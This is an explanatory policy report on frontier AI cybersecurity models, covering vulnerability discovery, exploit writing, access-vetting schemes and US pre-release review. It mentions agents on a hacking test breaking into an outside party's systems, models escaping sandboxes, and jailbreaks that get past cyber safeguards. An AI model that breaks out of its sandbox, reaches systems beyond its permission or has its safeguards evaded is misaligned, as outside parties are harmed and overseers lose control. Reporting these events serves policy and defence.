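# Who Controls the Most Powerful AI Cybersecurity Tools, and How International Security Standards Could Be Maintained

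## What are these tools, and what does controlling them mean?

These AI tools are models that can search software for security flaws, work out how to break in through them, and help to repair them. The strongest are frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, make the best-documented ones. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to offer it to the public, because attackers could use it as well as defenders. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before equally capable models became common. OpenAI later limited what most customers can do with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. For now, private companies largely decide who may use these tools.

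### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a company sells a program that hospitals use to receive X-ray images over the internet. Each image file begins with a number giving its length. The program sets aside that much memory and then copies the image in, but the programmer forgot to check the number against the file's real length. If someone sends a long file labelled as a short one, the excess data overwrites whatever the program kept in neighbouring memory. This mistake is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, hardware or a cryptographic method that lets someone do what the designer meant to prevent. As long as nobody who could fix it knows about it, it is also a zero-day, and no patch (a corrected version of the faulty code) exists.

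Someone first has to notice the missing check. People used to do this by reading code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of random files and watching for crashes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method used by Anthropic's researchers. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to look for a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might lie, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report. To spread the work, the researchers had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting, then set separate copies to work on the most promising files. In the hospital program, the file that reads incoming images would rank near the top. The researchers ran this procedure,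 which an attacker could also follow, a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash the machine remotely.

A vulnerability does no harm by itself. An attacker needs an exploit, which is a method or program that uses the vulnerability to break in. In the hospital example, the exploit is an image file built so that the spilled bytes give the attacker control of the server. Modern systems have several layers of protection, so an exploit often has to combine several flaws, and until recently that took an expert. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. The model produced one attack on the Linux operating system in less than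 a day for under $2,000. Defenders want exploits too, because a working one proves that a flaw is real and helps them decide what to fix first.

Someone who finds a flaw and wants it fixed tells the software company privately and publishes the details only after a fix is released or a deadline passes. This is called coordinated disclosure. The company must then confirm the report, judge how serious the flaw is, and write, test and release a patch (in this case perhaps one line that compares two lengths). AI can help with much of this, from sorting duplicate reports to drafting the patch. When human contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports, they gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. But people still had to check the reports, and as of April, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found.

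The most difficult period begins when the patch is released. The hospital stays exposed until it installs the new version, and anyone can compare the old code with the new to see which check was missing. Carlini and colleagues gave the model only the public identifier of a known flaw and a reference to the code change, and it produced working exploits without further help. Each exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. AI can also speed up the writing of patches, but it cannot do much for a hospital that is afraid to restart its imaging system on a working day.

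Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic nonetheless expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run. They point to fuzzers, which also raised fears of helping attackers and are now a standard part of defence. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because these models can both find crashes and write exploits, while a fuzzer only finds the crashes. The researchers also say attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly.

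### Why the tool is a general-purpose model

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's hacking skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work unaided, rather than from training aimed at hacking. This is unsurprising, because spotting a missing length check takes much the same understanding of code as writing the check properly. An ability that serves both defence and attack is called a dual-use capability. An exploit for one brand of phone has a narrow use, and its owner can lock it away or a patch can make it worthless. A frontier model is harder to restrict because it also writes payroll software and summarises contracts, and its maker wants to sell it widely.

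A company that wants to restrict the dangerous part therefore has to put barriers around a product it otherwise sells freely. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) presented as both its most capable broadly deployed model and its first to reach the company's top level of cyber danger. At launch, the public could use it for defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but not for building exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Anthropic goes further and sells the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

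Such barriers also hinder honest work, because a request to test a hospital's image reader for flaws looks much the same whether it comes from the manufacturer or a thief. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's public models block most cyber work and that it is still trying to reduce false alarms. How much the models block changes over time. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic maintains that its protection is as strong as before.

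Users can sometimes get round a model's restrictions with specially designed requests, called jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring, which could stop some of the remaining 8.5%, but an attacker can try many times.

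Because the tool is general, there is also a limit to what any one company can achieve by holding back. If hacking skill comes with good coding and reasoning, every developer whose models get better at those will probably build something similar, whether or not it means to, and may restrict it differently or not at all.

### What the models can do

Anthropic's most striking evidence is Mythos Preview's success at writing exploits. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser, all since patched, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They also ran Mythos Preview and two earlier models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-step scale. Mythos Preview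 reached the top step, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. The earlier models each reached the third step once and went no higher. Anthropic says it has also found thousands of serious zero-days, but outsiders cannot yet check most of them because the company will not describe unpatched flaws. It has published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports so that readers can later confirm that the reports existed in April.

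The UK government's AI Security Institute published an independent assessment, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. However, the simulated company had no security staff, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but that its ability to attack well-defended ones was unknown.

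OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of these simulations, and the institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. NIST, the US government's standards agency, later found that four publicly released models with private weights had finished The Last Ones, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. It also found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), finished it in 1 of 10.

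In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and assessed two skills separately. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The size of Mythos Preview's jump is uncertain, but even the low end of the interval is ahead of the trend.

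The case is weaker for finding vulnerabilities. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded rose above the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, just as Project Glasswing began. But the project also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a search on that scale with older models might have found many of the same flaws. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it unprompted in a large program. The most telling case is curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at discovery,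 and that the newer one's advantage probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. That advantage may matter a good deal in practice, because much of the delay in the hospital example came from people checking reports.

OpenAI has since judged that GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical", its top level of danger. A model is Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have contained some of the answers, so it assembled 20 more recent cases. On those, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%, according to the OpenAI figures in noze's *GPT-6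 Astra*. Astra's 39.0% is a better guide than its 100% to how it would do on new targets. During the test on recent cases, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit.

Tests on real software and hardware by the security firm Irregular also showed rapid but incomplete progress. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

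The most recent results, from 1 December 2026, answer part of the question that the AI Security Institute left open in April. The institute and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many recommended defensive practices. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers did not deliberately plant a way in, unlike in The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not expect the same help. Thesis9's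 *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Even so, good design alone did not keep the model out, and the cost would deter hardly anyone.

Anthropic's newest model has no comparable test result, because the institute has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better at discovering vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). The claim is plausible given the steady gains before it, but it does not show which company is ahead.

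### Four meanings of control

People who ask who controls these tools may have any of four powers in mind, and the same party need not hold them all.

One form of control is possession of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever has them can run the model without its maker's consent and leave out the maker's filters. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the weights of Mythos and Astra. But holding the weights does not guarantee that a model will follow instructions. In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after agents working on a hacking test broke into an outside party's systems, in what it calls the Hugging Face incident.

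Granting access to a model is separate from holding its weights, because customers can use the model over the internet without having them. The companies decide who gets access through vetting schemes such as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, though the US government now also has a say.

Someone then has to decide what happens to the flaws. A researcher who finds the hole in the hospital program can report it, sell it, keep it quiet or use it, and the company that provided the model may never learn which. At present the decision rests with whoever ran the search and, once they report the flaw, with the maker of the faulty product. Anthropic has committed to publishing details of a vulnerability within 135 days of reporting it. Until the flaws are patched, Anthropic's list of them is worth stealing, because a thief who had it would no longer need the model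 to find them.

Finally, there are the security rules that everyone follows, such as which encryption methods count as safe and how quickly an organisation must install updates. Governments, standards organisations and large technology companies share the work of setting them. These rules do not depend on who has which model. If hospitals had to install urgent patches within two days, an attacker would have two days after the patch was released to use the X-ray flaw, whether the exploit came from Mythos, a stolen copy of it or a person working by hand.

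## How do AI companies choose who gets access?

Anthropic and OpenAI both vet users before giving them access to their strongest cyber models, but the companies initially differed on how widely to offer access. Anthropic started with a few dozen organisations. OpenAI opened its programme to anyone who could show that they did defensive security work, and kept its most permissive model for a smaller group. Both companies now run tiered application schemes, in which people who want to do more dangerous work have to prove more about themselves.

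### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), members could use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to run simulated attacks on their own systems. Credits worth $100 million covered most of the early use. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Anthropic also donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

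In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and this time it explained its choices. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and each maintained code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, because one repair at a large supplier protects all its customers, but it puts small suppliers at a disadvantage. The maker of the X-ray program in the earlier example might sell to only a few hundred hospitals, so it would rank low on this measure even though an attack through its product could close operating theatres.

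Anthropic always considered 200 organisations too few. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. The company could not hand-pick that many, so it needed other ways to grant access.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic first divided a model into Fable and Mythos versions on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards that check for risky requests in areas such as cybersecurity. When they detect one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a message about the switch. Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing members with some of those safeguards removed. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

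Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that switching occurred in under 5% of sessions on average. Security staff must have encountered it far more often, since the safeguards are designed to detect the kind of work they ordinarily do. The US government suspended access to both models later that month. Access was restored by 1 July, with a new filter on Fable that Poireault (2026) describes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

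The split let Anthropic sell the model's coding ability to everyone without also selling its hacking ability. But the hacking ability is now behind a filter that anyone with an ordinary account can try to get past. With Mythos Preview, an outsider first had to get an account. Even so, a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

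In August Anthropic added a third form of access, through products that run Mythos in the background. Business customers can have its Claude Security tool scan code they own with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, and a person has to approve every patch. Customers cannot ask the model for an exploit because they never write to it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only specific outputs such as a patch. This seems right about misuse by customers, but someone who stole the scan results could still use a detailed description of an unpatched flaw.

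### Anthropic's current rules

In October, Anthropic made its existing Cyber Verification Program the main route to Mythos. By then the program had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes as follows.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
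| Red Team Access | Developing exploits, authorised simulated attacks | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

Glasswing members are moving to Specialized Access, where the US government helps to review every application.

Applicants must first prove their identity. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants also describe the work they plan to do. Red Team Access requires background checks, devices the organisation controls, and evidence of competence. For a company's own testing team, that evidence could be professional certificates, published research or a redacted report of an earlier test. The team must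 also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An outside testing firm can qualify with a single credential, such as a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability.

Anthropic continues to monitor customers after approving them. It keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse, though some customers are exempt. It forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline in every tier. It can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees policy violations. A firm needs separate approval to use Mythos on behalf of clients, and the clients may not write to the model themselves. The price has kept falling. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April.

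### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. On 14 April, a week after Glasswing began, it announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI rejects the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposes using objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automating them over time.

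The announcement also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI planned to offer it to the highest tiers of approved users, starting with a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Most approved users would get ordinary models with fewer refusals. The Next Web contrasted Glasswing's roughly fifty organisations with thousands of vetted defenders using GPT-5.4-Cyber, which overstated how widely OpenAI planned to offer the model.

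Two examples from May show how the access levels differ. In the first, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a harmless scanner instead. With Trusted Access, the same model builds the exploit and a vulnerable test server. In the second, the user asks for the attack to be run against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, writes a program for attacking live sites and uses it to break into the test server. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the permissive version was not meant to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5, only to refuse fewer requests, so at that point OpenAI was mostly restricting what users were permitted to do with the model.

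That changed in August, when OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at some kinds of hacking as well. It also reorganised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue, which suits most defenders, removes the outer filters from general models, and Daybreak Red gives access to the specialised cyber models. On an internal set of requests for things like chained exploits and ways round a login, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). A researcher who needs to write exploits therefore needs Red, though Blue may help a hospital's security team investigate a break-in.

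OpenAI checks identities, requires applicants to sign legal statements, restricts how the models may be used and monitors use. Since September, individuals in Daybreak have also had to protect their accounts with a hardware security key, a small device that proves the owner is present. Individuals can apply for both Blue and Red, whereas Anthropic limits individuals to its lowest tier. OpenAI also gives maintainers of selected open-source projects credits and access to a scanning tool, and by April its free scans had reached more than 1,000 projects.

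OpenAI has been more cautious with its latest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it released on 5 November and rated Critical. It went first to a select group of Daybreak Red customers, with the rest to follow, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI was restricting its most dangerous model much as Anthropic had done in April, while Anthropic was now widening access. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) gives the model's price as $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, two and a half times that of Mythos 5.2.

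### A method for deciding: differential access

In 2025, before either programme existed, researchers proposed differential access, a general method for making these choices. It means shaping who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. They thought AI companies paid too much attention to how criminals might misuse a model and too little to which defenders needed it. If a company refuses everyone, attackers can still use an open-weight model, steal a better one or build their own, while defenders who obey the rules go without.

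The method offers three approaches, which run from open to closed:

- **Promote Access** is for capabilities that carry little risk. The developer releases the tool widely and may pay for training, early access or subsidies, because many defenders will not adopt it unaided.
- **Manage Access** is for medium and some higher risks. The developer checks users' identities, matches what they can do to what they need, and monitors them. This reaches more defenders than a short list would, but it is harder to run.
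- **Deny by Default** is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give many users the attacking power of a state. Only a few thoroughly vetted defenders get in. In the most extreme version, only the developer and governments do.

To choose between approaches to access, a developer first assesses what the model can do, including what others might build on it. It then decides what it wants to achieve, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source code, and looks at which defenders could help. It judges each defender on maturity, which is the ability to use the tool well and keep it safe, and on criticality, which is how much the rest of society or other defenders depend on that defender. The more capable the model, the more maturity a defender generally needs to qualify. If a highly critical defender falls short, the developer has reason to help it another way, for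 example by offering a weaker tool or a supervised place to work. The developer can therefore use different approaches for different defenders, even with the same model.

The researchers also sketched four schemes. The first, an example of Promote Access, gives many start-ups and established suppliers early access and financial incentives to build security products for critical infrastructure. The second and third are forms of Manage Access. One lets a large number of independent security researchers use dual-use abilities, such as writing exploits, under monitoring to improve open-source software. The other brings together a small, trusted group of important defenders to reduce vulnerabilities and experiment with new models. In the fourth, an example of Deny by Default, almost nobody may use the model, but its operator, perhaps a government, uses it to stage realistic attacks on other organisations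 and tells them what it found.

Project Glasswing closely resembles the small trusted group, and Trusted Access for Cyber resembles the scheme for independent researchers. Products that run Mythos in the background partly resemble the fourth scheme, since the customer gets the results while someone else holds the model. OpenAI does the same through consulting and security firms such as Accenture and CrowdStrike, which use its cyber models for their customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that access to the models stays with the partner firm.

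### Three defenders

A hospital is highly critical but usually has low maturity. It may have a handful of IT staff and old, fragile machines. If it received an unrestricted Mythos, it would struggle to use the model safely, and its access could be easy to steal. Under the 2025 method, the hospital should get simple defensive tools with help to install them, and a specialist firm should do the dangerous testing. Today's rules allow this, since a hospital can apply for Defense Access or buy the service from an approved firm. But the hospital cannot repair the X-ray program, because the manufacturer owns the code. Giving the manufacturer access would therefore probably help the hospital more than giving the hospital an account.

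An open-source maintainer may be a single volunteer whose code runs inside thousands of products. Their criticality is high and they may be highly skilled, but they have no security department and no company to vouch for them. The method favours managed access for such people, with monitoring in place of corporate paperwork. Anthropic accepts maintainers for Defense Access, which lets them confirm a vulnerability but not develop exploits. It also offers regular free scans to open-source projects. More scanning can make matters worse for a volunteer who already has a backlog of reports to check, so it helps that Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in August, also supports patching. However, the fund provides Claude credits rather than money for maintainers' time.

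A national cyber agency usually scores high on both maturity (how well it could use the tool) and criticality (how much depends on it), and would qualify even under Deny by Default. But many governments that defend networks also attack them, and neither score measures what else an agency might use the tool for. The scores also don't determine which countries' agencies should qualify. Anthropic has a route for government testing teams, but at its top tier one government helps to judge all the applicants, and the European Union has had to negotiate for access.

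### Should companies make this choice?

The best argument for letting companies decide who gets access is speed. Anthropic went from giving access to about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks, and was taking open applications for Mythos six months after the launch. If Anthropic was right that rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months, a new licensing authority might still have been hiring staff when they did. A company can also correct its mistakes quickly. Fable 5 had its new filter about three weeks after release.

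Companies also know their models best, because they test them before anyone else can and see how customers use them. This is a good reason to let them decide what a model should refuse, but a weaker reason to let them decide who needs it, which depends on knowledge of hospitals, water companies and foreign governments. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged in June that its first group had not represented power, water and healthcare well.

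The most serious objection is that nobody gave these companies the authority to choose. An American company may think first of the large suppliers its customers depend on, while someone in a small country may want their own cyber agency to come first. If two rival governments claim to run a country, a company that helps one secure its networks has taken a side. A company can fairly reply that every seller chooses its customers, and that it could not avoid a choice because releasing Mythos to everyone or to no one would also have harmed people. But this does not mean the company should choose alone. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it suggested at the launch of Glasswing that an independent body might eventually take over such projects. For now, an applicant whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic decides again.

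Objective checks leave less room for favouritism, as OpenAI argues, but OpenAI still decides which checks count, and it first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a group it had selected. Such rules are most useful when outsiders can test whether the company followed them.

Critics also point to the companies' financial interests. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that selective access lets both companies earn money from risky models while they consider selling shares to the public. The Next Web reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch of Mythos "very much a PR play" but also thought that the people panicking about it were right. Profit can also be a reason to widen access, since Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview off the market, and it has since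 cut the price. The effect on competition is a greater worry. A security firm with Mythos can find things that a rival without it cannot, and Anthropic, which decides who gets access, also sells its own security product.

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetting favours companies that can afford the compliance work, while independent maintainers have to deal with whatever automated tools find. Anthropic has made some allowance for this: a small testing firm without the usual credentials can still get Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Starting with large suppliers is also reasonable because their repairs reach the most people, but that reason weakens each month as the most important code gets checked and attackers look for easier targets.

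Independent researchers have the strongest complaint. They find many of the flaws that companies miss, yet Anthropic bars them from its two upper tiers however good their record is. Its caution is understandable, because checking someone's ID doesn't reveal their intentions, and a lone researcher has no employer to supervise them. But a complete ban is not the only option, since OpenAI lets individuals apply for Daybreak Red, with hardware keys and monitoring. Anthropic could, for example, let researchers who have published vulnerabilities write exploits on an isolated machine that it controls. This would cost more to supervise than an ordinary account, and Anthropic would have to decide whether the extra flaws found justified the expense.

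## What say does the US government have before release?

No federal law requires an AI company to get a licence before releasing a model, but since June 2026 the US government has asked developers for early access to the models that are best at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, decides which models count. Companies can formally refuse, but they have reason to be careful about doing so, because that June the government made Anthropic suspend two models and asked OpenAI to delay one of its own.

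### What the order asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China, Newsday reports. The final order asks companies for 30 days of access. An earlier draft asked for 90, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

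Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can hack, and to choose a threshold. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend government networks and critical infrastructure. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify for being dangerous in another field, such as biology.

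Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company that takes part can ask, while it is still building a model, whether the model will be covered. If so, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", the organisations that may use it before the public. The company and the government choose those partners together. Under the order's text, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, although Breaking Defense (2026) describes them as running up to public release. A company that planned to give its model to banks and power companies on 1 July would give officials access from 1 June at the earliest. The order sets no timetable for public release, so the public might wait until autumn.

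It also doesn't say what happens if officials find something alarming on day 29. It gives them no power to extend the review and doesn't require the company to fix anything. A final clause rules out using section 3 to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the clause applies only to that section, and another part of the order preserves every power agencies already have under other laws.

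A developer can stay out of the framework, but as Breaking Defense points out, it cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. The label has little direct effect on a company that refuses to cooperate, but it could matter more to customers, because the order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order provides no new funding for this, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it is unclear who would pay.

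The Congressional Research Service sees other possible gaps. Large developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short. Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests, but too short to develop new ones like Zero Energy, which took Britain's AI Security Institute months to build. The service also warns that government systems holding sensitive details of several companies' models could attract attackers.

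### A framework that few people have read

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August, White House staff went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The public has not seen the thresholds or the list of trusted partners.

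Most of what is known about the contents comes from unnamed people. They told reporters that a model is covered if it is closed (its developer keeps the weights private), state-of-the-art and a national security risk, but one of Nolan's sources said nobody had clearly defined the last two terms. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies then review it in a high-security environment that records who uses it, and the company's own employees may have only limited access in the meantime. Limiting employees' access could be useful because some of the agents that broke into outside systems in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident were running on an unreleased model, a danger that a review of customer use alone would have missed.

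Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) confirms that the White House left open-weight models out of the voluntary testing. This spares their developers a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The testing also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, though a voluntary American scheme would probably never have reached them. The gap matters more for American open-weight models. Developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a test before release would be more valuable for these models than for any others.

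There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If developers knew the questions, the answers could end up in a model's training data, as OpenAI feared had happened with ExploitBench. Publishing the test would also reveal to other governments which abilities the NSA considers dangerous. These reasons do not apply to the rules for choosing partners or the steps of the review. The order classifies only the benchmark and neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework.

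Secrecy also favours the companies that took part in the discussions. A start-up that does not know the review threshold cannot tell whether its next model will need a month of review, while its largest competitors can plan for one. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

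It is also unclear whether the framework limits sharing models with foreign governments. The order doesn't limit sharing, but it doesn't promise them access. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, it was unclear in August whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, and the European Union declined to comment. On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed this as unanswered, along with which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Some sharing continues, since Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra. But that test does not show whether Britain could have had the model during the American review, or whether a country with weaker ties to Washington could have had it at all.

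### Do companies need permission?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now in effect licenses the release of AI models. Conner, who listed the open questions in October, also wrote this article, and his case rests mainly on events in June and July. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone but, at the government's request, began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

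OpenAI agreed to the delay, but it had just seen what had happened to a competitor. Conner argues that a request backed by such an example is not really voluntary. People with very different politics agree. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, who calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more burdensome than President Biden's policy.

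The administration replies that companies share their models by choice and that the order rules out licensing. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the government's access as an "early look". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president has praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 29 September the White House added a second voluntary arrangement, a one-page accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that Trump called it "morally binding". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but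 called it only "a start".

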